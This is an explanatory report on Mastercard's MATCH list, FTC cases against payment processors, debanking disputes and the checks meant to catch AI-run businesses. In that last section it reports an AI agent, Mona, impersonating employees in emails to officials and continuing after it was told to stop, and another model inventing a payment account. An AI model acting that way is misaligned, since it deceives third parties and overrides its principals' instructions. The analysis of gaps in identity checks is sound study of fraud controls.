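The shop meets both conditions with about 20 disputes a month. That is far below Visa's minimum of 1,500 events a month and below the 100 disputes that Mastercard's monitoring program requires. A merchant can therefore qualify for a MATCH listing without having been in a monitoring program.

A seller of expensive goods can qualify for listing with a single dispute. The kitchen seller in the underwriting example makes 20 sales a month at $5,000 each, or 60 in three months. One disputed kitchen is 1.7 percent of those 60 sales and exactly $5,000. The seller is listed only if its account closes, so it has good reason to settle that complaint before changing processors.

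The wording of the rule is unclear. It compares disputes "over the previous three months" with sales "in that month", without saying which month. The difference matters for a shop with 10,000 sales and 100 disputes a month, worth $50 each:

| Reading | Calculation | Ratio | Over 1.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of disputes, three months of sales | 300 ÷ 30,000 | 1% | No |
| Three months of disputes, one month of sales | 300 ÷ 10,000 | 3% | Yes |

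The second reading would in effect cut the limit to 0.5 percent for a shop with steady sales. The Green Sheet's *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro* favours the first reading and treats the old ambiguity about the period as settled. The first reading is more sensible because it compares disputes and sales over the same period, but the 2025 text still contains the words "in that month".

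Stripe describes a different test: a dispute rate above 1 percent and at least $5,000 in disputes in a single month. The shop with 60 disputes would not meet it if its disputes were spread evenly across the months, because they would total only $2,000 a month. Stripe's page also includes three codes missing from the 2025 manual, for stolen card data used at other shops, fraud convictions and collusion, so it may partly reflect older rules. As in the monitoring programs, winning the disputes later makes no difference.

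Code 5 applies if fraud reaches 8 percent of sales by value over three months, with at least ten fraudulent payments totaling $5,000 or more. (The manual's wording is garbled here too, but Stripe also treats the $5,000 as a total.) A shop with sales of up to $62,500 in that period would meet both thresholds after ten $500 payments with stolen cards.

Visa's own terminated-merchant database has much higher numerical limits than MATCH. According to Stripe, a merchant can be listed for having 1,000 disputes and a ratio of 1.8 percent in one month, or $250,000 of fraud and the same ratio, if it has also failed to fix the problem adequately. Small merchants below these limits can still be listed, because Visa also has a code for breaking the merchant agreement.

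### How a search finds the owners

A MATCH record covers the business and up to five principal owners. Mastercard defines a principal owner here as anyone who owns, controls or has rights to the merchant or its account. The definition has no 25 percent threshold, so it could include a small shareholder or a manager with no ownership stake.

Suppose an acquirer lists the lamp shop and Ana then forms a new company to sell candles. The new company has its own name, tax number, address and website, so none of these match the old record. But any one of the following details about Ana produces a possible match:

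- her first and last name, with or without her date of birth
- her Social Security number, or a national identity number outside the US
- her driving licence number and the state that issued it
- her home address
- her phone number or email address

Ben, who owned 30 percent of the lamp shop through a holding company, could have the same trouble if he later opened a bakery, even if he never knew about the shop's disputes.

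The software also looks for names that sound alike or contain a likely typing error. It treats "Lee", "Li" and "Leigh" as possible matches, as well as "Easy" and "EZ". This makes it harder to avoid a match by changing the spelling of a name, but it also produces false matches. Two unrelated people called Maria Lopez would match on name alone, so the acquirer has to check that the record concerns its applicant. Many companies share a registered agent's address, so Mastercard requires the acquirer to include the suite or box number when it lists a company at such an address.

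An acquirer can list only the people whose names it has. Mastercard requires the details on MATCH to be the same as those in the merchant's application, so if the owner was a nominee, the nominee is listed and the person in control may not be. MATCH can still make nominees harder to reuse. Apex used at least 13 of them for more than 40 US accounts, or about three accounts each. If acquirers had listed each nominee when they closed that person's first account, Apex would have needed new nominees much sooner.

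### Alerts about existing merchants

MATCH can also affect a merchant's existing accounts. If an acquirer checks MATCH for a merchant and another acquirer lists that merchant within the next 365 days, the first acquirer gets an alert. A merchant that opened accounts with two acquirers in January and loses one in June may therefore lose the other.

A merchant's account with another acquirer is less likely to be affected if it was opened long before the termination. If that acquirer made its only MATCH query about the merchant two years before the termination, it gets no alert. Alerts stay on the screen for only 30 days, and the batch reports that some acquirers use include each alert only once, so a facilitator that doesn't check them regularly could miss one.

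A search can also show that another acquirer has asked about the same merchant in the past year. A listed merchant that applies to dozens of processors, hoping that one won't notice the listing, may look more suspicious as a result. Kopelman, who runs a payments company, advises against this approach in a column for The Green Sheet and thinks a processor is highly unlikely to miss the listing.

### Accepting a listed merchant

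Mastercard's manual explicitly allows acquirers and facilitators to accept a merchant listed on MATCH, though people often describe the list as a blacklist that bans merchants from taking cards.

In practice, a listing can come close to a ban. The Green Sheet reports that many acquirers refuse listed merchants whatever the reason code, and that the others charge them much more. Stripe generally refuses listed merchants but will consider one that proves an extenuating circumstance, such as identity theft.

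Processors need to take particular care with code 14, which covers identity theft, because the person listed may be the victim. Mastercard advises acquirers to make sure that the applicant is the real person, who may not know about the earlier account. A processor that automatically rejects every match would turn away victims because of applications that thieves made in their names.

### Asking for removal

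The manual gives only two grounds for removing a listing early:

- **Error.** The acquirer tells Mastercard that it added the merchant by mistake.
- **Compliance with the data security standard.** This applies only to code 12. The acquirer confirms that the merchant now complies, and a forensic examiner certified by Mastercard provides a letter or certificate. If the acquirer won't send the request, the merchant can send it.

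Reducing disputes after being listed does not qualify a merchant for removal from MATCH. A shop that had three months of high disputes and then two years with none stays on the list for the full five years.

The merchant first has to find out who listed it and why. Mastercard requires the acquirer to give the merchant the reason code and the identification number of whoever added the record. Stripe says it doesn't disclose MATCH information to its users, which seems to conflict with that rule, at least for listings Stripe made itself. A merchant can instead email Mastercard at its address for business owners. According to Kopelman, Mastercard provides the details but doesn't answer complaints.

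The merchant then writes to the acquirer that made the listing. The request must contain the business's name, its address, a principal owner's name and any web address. The acquirer has seven calendar days to answer questions about a listing and 30 to answer a request for removal, which it can refuse. The Green Sheet notes that acquirers previously had no obligation to respond and that many facilitators routinely ignored such inquiries.

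The manual says explicitly that a merchant doesn't need a lawyer to make this request. A lawyer may help if the acquirer refuses and the facts are complicated, but can't get a correct code 4 listing removed just because the merchant has improved.

The merchant should ask early, because a listing lasts five years but the acquirer has to keep its MATCH records for only two years after the merchant's agreement ends. If the merchant learns of the listing in the third year, the evidence may be gone. Stripe generally has no obligation to keep a merchant's data after the contract ends, so the merchant should download its sales and dispute records while it still has access.

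### Using the list to collect debts

Some merchants owe their processor money when they leave, such as a cancellation fee or the amount of an unpaid dispute. Mastercard forbids acquirers from using MATCH, or threatening to use it, to collect money over minor matters. An acquirer that told a shop to pay a $300 cancellation fee or be listed on MATCH would risk a penalty.

An unpaid bill is not itself a reason code, but the acquirer could list an insolvent shop over the same $300 because code 9 covers a merchant that can't pay its debts or probably won't be able to. Kopelman counts owing money to a processor among the causes of listings that a merchant can't get around. Under the 2025 rules, a merchant that can afford to pay but disputes the bill should have grounds to object.

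### Listings that acquirers withdrew

The best-documented reversals come from lawyers' accounts, not court judgments. Stripe's contract sends most disputes to individual arbitration, which is usually private, so some cases may never become public. Two lawyers who handle MATCH disputes, Eugene Rome and Brad Cebeci, described four successful removals to The Green Sheet without naming the merchants:

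- A processor froze two accounts after mistaking their transactions for unauthorised ones. It admitted the error and restored the accounts, but both code 4 listings stayed until someone documented the mismatch.
- An acquirer listed a merchant over the business names on its customers' card statements. The sales firm and the payment gateway had approved and enabled those exact names.
- A merchant listed for excessive chargebacks had been below Mastercard's limits. The acquirer's listing came off once the merchant's side supplied the dispute figures.
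- An acquirer listed a merchant for fraud during a public controversy, although there had been no fraud, laundering or illegal sales. It withdrew the listing after acknowledging that it had closed the account only to protect its reputation.

The lawyers chose cases they had won, so these four don't show how often acquirers make mistakes or agree to correct them. The third case should have been the easiest to prevent, because the acquirer already had the sales and dispute figures and only had to divide one by the other. The fourth shows that a processor can be free to drop a controversial merchant and still have no valid reason to list it on MATCH.

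## Liability for merchants' fraud and the dispute over cutting off lawful trades

For more than 20 years, the FTC has been suing processors for keeping merchants that cheat customers. Since 2025, the federal government has also threatened action over processors dropping merchants that are doing nothing wrong.

### How the FTC reaches processors

The FTC mainly relies on two rules. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids giving substantial help to a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is deceiving people.

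| | Unfair practices (FTC Act) | Substantial assistance (Telemarketing Sales Rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | Any | Telemarketing |
| The processor knew of the fraud | Liable | Liable |
| It deliberately avoided finding out | Liable | Liable |
| It should have known but didn't | Liable | Not liable |

The FTC only recently took the position that an unfairness claim against a processor requires knowledge of the merchant's fraud. Ferguson and Meador (2026) wrote in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* that the agency had never formally said so, although it had never sued a processor without evidence of such knowledge. They reasoned that some bad merchants get past even a careful processor, and that processors liable for all of them would refuse everyone but long-established businesses. This is the two commissioners' reading of the law, and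 a later commission could change it.

The "should have known" standard is still broad, because the FTC will treat a processor as knowing whatever it would have found by making the checks that the card networks require. If a facilitator skips the MATCH query for a coaching company that another acquirer has listed for fraud, Mastercard's penalty is at most $5,000, but the FTC could hold the facilitator responsible for the company's fraud as if it had seen the listing. The FTC would have to show more under the telemarketing rule, for instance that the facilitator skipped the query because it expected a bad result. A low dispute rate isn't a complete defence under the FTC Act if other facts pointed to fraud.

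The choice of rule also affects how much money the FTC can recover. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC can't get refunds for consumers under the section of the FTC Act it had long used for that purpose. Unless a processor agrees to pay, the FTC now usually has to show a violation of a rule, such as the telemarketing rule, to recover money.

### First Data and Allied Wallet

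First Data was one of the largest US processors. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) concerns merchants that First Data accepted through First Pay Solutions, a sales firm owned by Vincent Ko. First Pay did the initial underwriting and promised to cover its merchants' disputes. It allegedly opened hundreds of accounts, many in the names of shell companies, for four schemes, one of which charged stolen cards.

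According to the FTC, First Data's own staff noticed many of these accounts:

- **April 2012.** Refunds and disputes came to between 27 and 36 percent at ten business-coaching accounts, whose websites shared the same misspellings. First Data and First Pay processed at least another $3.2 million through them.
- **January 2013.** First Data and its acquiring bank, Wells Fargo, graded First Pay a "Fail" but left it to fix its own problems.
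- **July 2013.** First Data let First Pay approve high-risk merchants with up to $3 million in yearly sales on its own. The limit had been $1 million.
- **August 2014.** A risk manager warned of dozens of web-hosting accounts that one person had opened from Panama. The two companies processed over $17 million through such accounts after staff had flagged them.

First Pay's merchants once had more than 300,000 disputes in less than a year. Wells Fargo ended the arrangement in November 2014, and Visa made First Data pay $18.7 million the next month. An audit then found "no controls" over how this part of First Data's business accepted high-risk merchants. First Data bought First Pay's accounts in 2015 and hired Ko as a vice president in 2017.

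Fiserv's *First Data Merchant Services Agrees to Resolution with the Federal Trade Commission* emphasises that the matter involved a single sales firm, First Pay. But First Data and Wells Fargo had kept the right to reject any merchant it brought them, so First Data could have stopped these accounts at any time.

Allied Wallet, a payment facilitator based in California, allegedly helped its merchants disguise themselves. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2019) alleges that Allied set up UK shell companies for US merchants so that European acquirers would take them. This was so routine that Allied's checklist for opening accounts included an "EU Corporation". One client, Stark Law, threatened to sue people over debts they didn't owe, but its accounts were for websites that supposedly sold window valances, blankets and carpets.

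Many of these merchants came from Thomas Wells, a sales agent. A court had found in 2009 that Wells broke the FTC Act by processing payments for a fraud, but Allied kept accepting his merchants until at least late 2017. In 2016 Wells proposed splitting a large merchant's sales among several accounts and adding purchases on Allied's own prepaid cards, which would lower the merchant's dispute ratio. Allied's owner, Ahmad Khawaja, replied that he would make it work.

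| | First Data | Allied Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | It ignored warnings about a sales firm | It created shell companies and submitted false applications |
| Law | FTC Act and telemarketing rule | FTC Act only |
| Harm to customers | Tens of millions of dollars | More than $110 million, 79% of it through one pyramid scheme, TelexFree |
| Company's settlement | $40 million | A $110 million judgment, suspended once Khawaja gave up a house in Los Angeles |
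| Individuals' settlements | Ko paid about $270,000 | The chief operating officer, Mohammad Diab, paid $1 million |
| Restrictions on the company | It must oversee its sales firms, under an independent assessor for three years | It may not serve certain trades, such as debt collection, and must screen others strictly |
| Restrictions on individuals | Ko may not process for some high-risk merchants | Diab may not process payments at all |

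First Data paid a far larger settlement than Allied Wallet (FTC, 2019, for Allied; the FTC's announcement of the case for First Data). Allied allegedly did worse things, but First Data paid more because it had the money. A victim's chance of a refund therefore depends partly on how much money the scammer's processor has.

### The newest cases

The FTC settled with Paddle in 2025 and with Humboldt and Nuvei in September 2026. No court tested the allegations in these cases or in those against First Data and Allied Wallet. The case against Cliq, formerly CardFlex, is more informative because a judge ruled on the evidence.

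Cliq had agreed to a court order in 2015 that the FTC (2026) says was meant to stop it from enabling consumer fraud. The order barred Cliq from serving merchants on MATCH for reasons such as fraud or excessive disputes, and required it to investigate high dispute rates. In May 2026 the court held Cliq and two executives in contempt. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order* (2026) sets out what they had done:

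- Target Fulfillment, a supplement seller, admitted in March 2021 that it was running prepaid cards to lower its dispute rate. Cliq processed over $36 million more for it.
- Cliq processed about $72 million for another supplement seller, Limitless, after learning that it was on MATCH. It did so through shell companies that the seller's chief executive controlled.
- Cliq identified 168 merchants whose figures required an investigation under the order, but didn't investigate 77 of them.

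Cliq argued that it had looked into some of the MATCH listings and found them wrong. The judge replied that the order gave Cliq no power to overrule a listing, and she didn't decide whether the listings were correct.

The FTC asked for $52.9 million, the amount Cliq had processed for Target Fulfillment after refunds and disputes. Cliq said it had earned only $1.58 million in revenue from that client. The judge decided that customers' losses weren't the right measure for a processor and set the sanction at $6.5 million, about four times Cliq's revenue from Target Fulfillment and an eighth of what the FTC wanted. She also refused to put the company under a receiver or ban the executives from the industry, which Cliq presented as a vindication, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog.

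The FTC alleged that Nuvei had ignored its own policies, which barred merchants whose true ownership was unclear or hidden. Nuvei's underwriters described Reimage, the tech-support seller that Paddle also served, as "very bad". Brownell (2026) reports in *Nuvei agrees to monitoring, US$4.85M fine in FTC settlement* that staff took their evidence to the chief operating officer, who allegedly pressed them to process more of Reimage's sales.

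Nuvei's settlement with the FTC could also affect honest merchants. Its dispute rule works like the one in Paddle's order. It applies to any client with a dispute rate above 1 percent and more than 75 disputes in two of the past six months. Nuvei has 60 days to clear such a client or close its accounts.

Suppose a shop sells 8,000 phone cases a month at $20 each and has 90 disputes in each of March and April because its supplier sent the wrong model. Its dispute rate is 1.1 percent, so Nuvei must investigate, which includes making test purchases, searching for lawsuits, and calling banks and the Better Business Bureau. If Nuvei keeps 1 percent of sales, it earns $1,600 a month from the shop. It might well close the account to save the cost of the investigation.

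Nuvei also may not serve a merchant if it has reason to know that the merchant is on MATCH for fraud, laundering, excessive disputes or a few similar reasons. For Nuvei and Cliq, unlike most processors, such a listing amounts to a legal ban on serving the merchant, even if the acquirer was wrong to list it.

### Operation Choke Point

The best-known dispute over lawful businesses losing their accounts began in 2013, when the Justice Department started Operation Choke Point. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors, looking for those that helped fraudulent merchants take money from people's bank accounts. It relied on a 1989 law, FIRREA, which allows civil penalties for fraud that affects a federally insured bank. Most of the payments were ACH debits, not card sales.

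Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina was the first bank to settle, agreeing in January 2014 to pay $1.2 million. According to the government's complaint, a Texas processor had used the bank to debit about $2.4 billion from consumers, mostly for online payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans that borrowers repay from their next wages. For more than a dozen of the processor's merchants, customers' banks returned over 30 percent of debits, compared with an average of around 1.5 percent for all ACH debits.

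A high return rate is weaker evidence than a high dispute rate, because banks also return a debit when the account is short of money, as payday borrowers' accounts often are. But Four Oaks had also received hundreds of notices from people who swore they had never authorised the debits, which is good evidence that the bank should have asked questions.

Four Oaks earned about $850,000 in fees on the $2.4 billion, or 0.035 percent. A bank with margins that thin has little reason to work out which payday lenders are honest, and after a subpoena, the cheapest response is to drop all of them.

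Critics said that lawful businesses were being cut off, and some believed this was intended. They pointed to the FDIC's 2011 list of about 30 merchant categories it gave as examples of high-risk activity. The list included sellers of firearms, ammunition and tobacco alongside Ponzi schemes. Lawful lenders said that banks closed their accounts without giving a reason they could contest. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014 because it had led to misunderstandings.

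Several official reviews followed, and they reached different conclusions:

| Date | Source | Finding or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Staff of the House Oversight Committee | The Justice Department was choking off lawful businesses and had no legal authority to do so |
| July 2015 | The Justice Department's ethics office | Its lawyers had committed no professional misconduct |
| September 2015 | The FDIC's inspector general | The FDIC's part was inconsequential, and he found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. But some bankers thought it was discouraging them from serving those merchants, especially payday lenders |
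| August 2017 | The Justice Department, under a new administration | It called the operation "misguided" and said it was over |

Payday lenders sued the FDIC and other bank regulators in 2014. A judge refused them a preliminary injunction in 2017 because they hadn't shown they were likely to win. The FDIC settled in 2019 without paying anything, but acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies.

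The evidence against Four Oaks was strong, and two other banks also settled. An internal memo that the House committee published supports part of the critics' case. In it, Justice Department officials recognised that banks might be dropping legitimate lenders, but they decided not to change their plans and left it to the lenders to convince the banks. The evidence for a wider campaign against gun shops and other trades on the FDIC's list is much weaker. Nobody established how many lawful businesses lost accounts because of the operation, partly because banks seldom gave reasons.

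### The fair-banking measures of 2025 and 2026

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", which cites Operation Choke Point as an example of government abuse. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) summarises the order as barring financial institutions of any size from denying service because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or involvement in a lawful industry. However, the order instructs federal agencies, so it affects banks mainly through their regulators.

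The order told the regulators to stop considering reputation risk, the danger that a lawful customer will make a bank look bad. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would bar their examiners from criticising a bank on that ground. That December the OCC reported preliminary findings that several large banks had inappropriately turned away politically contentious industries, according to Parameter, a news site.

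None of this directly covers a processor that isn't a federally supervised bank. The FTC tried to fill that gap in March 2026, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. In the letter to Stripe, the FTC (2026) warned that refusing or closing accounts may break the FTC Act if it is inconsistent with Stripe's terms "or otherwise unfair". It cited news reports that Stripe had stopped processing payments for Trump's campaign website in 2021 and had cut off a family business selling gun accessories. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard were also warned not to "turn a blind eye" when their member banks do the same.

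| Measure | Banks | Processors | Card networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order's instructions to bank regulators | Yes | Only through their sponsoring banks | Only through their member banks |
| The FTC's letters | No, because the FTC Act exempts banks | PayPal and Stripe | Visa and Mastercard |
| Fair Access to Banking Act, as introduced in 2025 | Large ones | Mainly through banks and networks | Yes |

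The Fair Access to Banking Act, a 2025 bill, would forbid card networks to shut out law-abiding businesses over political or reputational concerns. The FIRM Act, also from 2025, would end the use of reputation risk by law, but only in bank supervision. Both bills predate the executive order, and their status may have changed.

The FTC's legal argument is untested, and part of it looks weak. Stripe's contract lets it close an account at any time, so few closures would be inconsistent with its terms. The argument is stronger where a company has made a specific promise. Stripe tells customers that it "does not discriminate based on political affiliation or viewpoints", so closing an account over the owner's politics could be deceptive. A published ban on an entire lawful trade, such as Stripe's on adult content, does not break that promise, so the FTC would have to show that the ban itself is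 unfair, which would be harder.

Processors have paid millions of dollars for keeping fraudulent merchants. The threat they face for cutting off lawful ones is much smaller. When the letters went out, Parameter reported that the FTC had announced no formal investigation of the four companies. A processor that is unsure about a small merchant therefore still risks more by keeping it than by dropping it.

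### Whether a processor can satisfy both demands

A processor can usually guard against fraud and still serve lawful trades by judging merchants on their conduct rather than their trade or opinions. The FTC's cases against processors rely on evidence such as false websites, hidden owners, complaints and extreme dispute rates, and none required a processor to drop a licensed gun shop with satisfied customers.

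The two sets of demands also overlap. The FTC accused Nuvei of ignoring its written policies in order to keep a profitable merchant, and it warned Stripe not to depart from its terms in order to drop an unpopular one. A processor with clear rules that it applies to everyone is in a better position on both counts. For each closure or contested approval, it would want to keep:

- the written rule it applied, and the date on which that rule took effect
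- the facts, such as dispute figures, customers' complaints, a licence or the result of a test purchase
- what it told the merchant, and the merchant's answer
- the name of the employee who decided, and any outside request to drop the merchant

To show that it treats different trades alike, a processor has to compare merchants with similar records, because the file on a single merchant explains only one decision. Suppose a processor serves 200 shops selling gun accessories and 200 selling camping gear, all with dispute rates below 0.5 percent. If it closed the accounts of 12 gun-accessory shops and 2 camping shops in a year, it should be able to explain the difference. There may be a good reason, such as 10 of the gun-accessory shops having shipped to states where their products are illegal. If the files contain no such reason, the processor has probably been closing accounts because of the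 trade.

The demands conflict for some merchants. A lawful payday lender may have a high return rate because its customers are poor. Operation Choke Point's investigators would have treated that rate as a warning sign, while the executive order's supporters would object if a bank dropped the lender because of its trade. The bank can separate possible fraud from customers' lack of money by counting only the debits that customers say they never authorised, but it has to pay someone to do this. A processor under an order like Nuvei's has less discretion, since it must close the account of any merchant it can't clear within 60 days and can't accept a merchant that another acquirer has listed for fraud, even wrongly.

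The card networks' rules cause another conflict, because an acquirer may drop a lawful merchant, such as a seller of adult games, for fear of Mastercard's penalty for brand damage. Good records won't help the acquirer in such a case, because they would show only that it acted to avoid a penalty. Only Mastercard, or a law that binds it, can remove that incentive.

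## Which checks stop a business with no accountable human

Suing a fraudulent merchant or its processor works only if there is someone to sue. Allied Wallet's owner had a house in Los Angeles to give up, and Apex stopped after the FTC sued its two principals.

AI systems can now write a shop's website, answer its customers and fill in its application forms, so a business might take cards with no accountable human. An accountable human is a real, correctly identified person who has agreed to answer for the account and can be reached, sued or prosecuted. That person doesn't have to do any of the work. Ana could let an AI agent (software that takes actions on its own towards a goal) run the whole lamp shop and still be accountable for it.

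### AI-run businesses in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented AI-run businesses all had a company behind them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model also took payments through Venmo, and for a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. Anthropic reported that the shop did better in a second phase with newer models.

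Andon Labs' founders then signed the lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and handed the shop to an AI agent called Luna, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post attributed to Luna, lists a bank account among the agent's tools. Luna refers problems it can't solve, such as a broken checkout tool, to a human "Board".

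A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. *The barista is human* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating. The café took in about $4,659 in two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Andon Labs had signed the lease and formally employed the staff. Andon Labs, or a company it owns, was presumably also the merchant for both businesses' card sales, since a processor needs a legal person as its customer.

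Mona also emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. If an agent did this on a merchant application, the application would name a real employee who hadn't applied, as with a stolen identity.

Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said in 2026 that the project's AI agent, Manfred, had formed its own corporation, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) notes that the IRS form for an employer identification number must name a "responsible party", a natural person who controls the entity. Either the form named a human, in which case Manfred isn't the controller on record, or it was inaccurate.

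### What each check needs

The table sorts the checks by what they need from an applicant.

| The check needs | Examples | What a business run by software lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A person who exists | The representative's details, the person with control, owners from 25%, and searches of sanctions lists and MATCH for their names | A date of birth and a personal taxpayer number |
| A person's live act | A selfie check, a verification call, signing a personal guarantee | A face, and personal assets to pledge |
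| Money or a record | Company registration, a tax number, a payout account, bank statements, a reserve | Nothing, once the company and its bank account exist |
| Sales | Dispute ratios, fraud reports, scam triggers, test purchases | Nothing |

Only the first two groups of checks involve a person, and processors often skip the step that someone must complete live, such as taking a selfie. Stripe may open a US account without a selfie if the representative's typed details match. The only live check may then be at the bank that holds the payout account, if that bank required one.

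A fluent voice on a verification call is no longer good evidence of a person, because the AI agent Luna held phone interviews with job applicants, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. A selfie check is stronger, but it works only if the software can recognise an AI-made face.

Checks on money and sales work the same way on an AI-run shop as on any other, but they can't reveal that an honest shop has no accountable human.

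### Five applicants

Suppose five AI-run businesses want to take cards in the US. The first names no human. The second uses a stolen identity, the third a paid nominee, the fourth a willing owner who leaves all the work to the AI, and the fifth somebody else's merchant account. The fifth has two rows in the table because the account can belong to a reseller, which examines its suppliers, or to an existing merchant, which can start selling an AI's products without a new application.

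| Applicant | What blocks it | What only delays it | What leaves a trail | What detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human named | The application form | Nothing | The failed application | Checks on sales, which it never reaches |
| Stolen identity | A selfie check, if the processor requires one and it works | Requests for documents at later thresholds | The payout account, the login history and the victim's tax form | Matching of typed details |
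| Paid nominee | Nothing reliable in a single application | A selfie check | The nominee, and anything that links her to other accounts | Identity documents |
| Willing owner | Nothing | Ordinary paperwork | The owner's verified identity and bank account | All the checks, because nothing is false |
| AI selling through a merchant of record | The reseller's identity check, if nobody completes it | A hold on payouts | The reseller's file and the payout account | The acquirer's MATCH query and the network's dispute ratio |
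| AI using an existing company's account | Nothing at the start | Nothing | The company's own file | The application checks, which the company passed earlier |

An application that names no human should fail before any money moves. Stripe requires a representative, a US bank requires a person who controls the business, and the IRS asks for a person before either of them does. But these requirements are the easiest to notice, so a business that wanted to hide the lack of a human would name someone.

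Whether a processor catches a stolen identity depends on which checks it chooses. A selfie check can stop the application, but matching typed details against records can't, because the details are correct. A later check may stop payouts only after the processor has paid out several weeks of sales. The account's records point first to the victim, who may be added to MATCH.

A paid nominee passes the identity checks in person. In the Apex case, investigators could follow the money and emails past the nominees to the men who controlled the companies. If software had hired the nominees, the same trail might end at a bank account and some rented computers. Somebody normally pays for those computers, so investigators would still have a lead, but they would have to look for it outside the processor's files.

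No check blocks a willing owner who has an AI agent run the business, and none should, because the owner is accountable. If Ana owns a shop, gives her real details and tells an AI agent to run it, the processor knows whom to contact. It may not know that the shop has no human staff, because processors usually ask who owns, controls and represents the company. Checkout.com comes closest to asking who runs it, because it wants the merchant's signatory to be the key decision-maker.

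**Someone else's account.** Stripe's merchant-of-record service suits an AI-run business because it excludes products that involve human work, but the supplier must still pass Stripe's identity checks. Existing accounts offer less protection, because if Andon Labs opened another AI-run shop under the same company, its processor might have no reason to identify anyone again. That is harmless if Andon Labs is the seller, but if the AI worked for another business, the arrangement would be transaction laundering, and checking the account holder's identity would not reveal it.

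### A person who answered once

A successful identity check shows that a person answered on a particular day, but not that they still direct the business or ever did.

The fintech company Meow requires little from the human owner when an AI agent applies for a business bank account. It opened its banking service to agents in April 2026 and began letting them form companies in late May. Meow's guide *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) explains that the agent fills in the application and sends the owner a link. The owner then "confirms their identity once" by entering a Social Security number, photographing a driving licence and taking a selfie, which takes about five minutes. A Miami Herald article described banks' demand for a human signature as a lock that "just came off", but Meow's instructions still include this identity check.

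These bank accounts can't accept card payments, but a merchant could use one to receive its payouts. A processor that relies on the bank's check is then relying on whatever the bank checked in those five minutes.

Processors do go back to existing merchants for updated information. Stripe did so in Europe in 2026, and EU law will require updates at least every five years. But an update doesn't necessarily require a merchant's representative to take part live again, and a representative could be gone for years before the next one. If 3 percent of representatives died, left or became unreachable each year without the processor hearing of it, the processor would have lost touch with about 14 percent of them after five years (1 − 0.97⁵).

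Businesses run by people also lose their owners, but a small shop usually stops delivering when that happens, so its customers complain and the processor finds out. An AI agent selling downloads could keep delivering and paying the bills from the company's account. Without a rise in disputes, the processor might not learn that the owner had died until it next needed something from her.

By default, Meow lets an agent prepare a payment, but a human must approve it before it goes out. This is much better evidence of continuing control than an old selfie, provided the person reads what she approves. But users can switch to full autonomy, which removes the approval step. Approving outgoing payments also doesn't show that anyone is watching what the shop sells.

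A person can be accountable for a business without controlling it. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI agents have no intentions, the law assigns responsibility to the people or companies they act for. On that view, an owner who never looks at her shop is still responsible for it. But the responsible party is often a limited company, and an identity check that confirms who owns the company doesn't make the owner liable for its debts.

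A short live confirmation every year would close part of this gap with little effort from most merchants. Processors would find dead and unreachable representatives sooner, but nominees would pass the check, and some honest merchants would miss the deadline and lose their payouts for a while.

### MATCH and replaceable companies

MATCH, Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, deters business owners because a listing that names them also applies to any new company they form. An operator that could replace both its companies and the people named on them would have much less to lose from being listed.

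To use invented figures, suppose Ana earns $30,000 a year from card sales and could make $20,000 by cheating her customers. Being listed as a terminated merchant for five years could cost her up to $150,000 in lost earnings. An operator with no lasting identity could start again for $2,000.

| | Ana | Operator that can start again |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the MATCH listing | −$150,000 | −$2,000 |
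| Result | −$130,000 | $18,000 |
| Result if it also loses a $25,000 reserve | −$155,000 | −$7,000 |

The listing is enough to deter Ana, but only the reserve deters the other operator. A processor can't demand a large reserve from every merchant, though, because most are honest and need their cash.

The argument is weaker if only the companies are replaceable. Arvanaghi (2026) says in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that each of a Meow customer's agents can run its own LLC, with its own account and card. But if Ana had 20 such companies, she would presumably be an owner of all of them. Once one was on MATCH, a search for any of the others should find her. Replaceable companies are therefore a problem for MATCH mainly when each has a different owner.

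Human fraudsters already weaken MATCH by using different people, as Apex did with its 13 nominees, so an AI operator wouldn't be the first to do so. A court could stop Apex's principals, but if a business had no principals, the only options left might be to close its accounts and seize its money. This remains hypothetical. Andon Labs, for example, has a name, staff and leases that it can't easily abandon. An AI-run shop with loyal customers and a well-known web address would also lose something by starting again.

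A more immediate weakness is that MATCH records businesses and their principal owners, not the software that runs them. Suppose 20 unrelated owners use the same AI agent, which often promises delivery dates it can't meet. If one shop is added to MATCH for excessive chargebacks, searches for the other 19 will find nothing, even though the same agent runs them, so acquirers would have to notice the pattern themselves.

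### Terms for accounts that agents open or run

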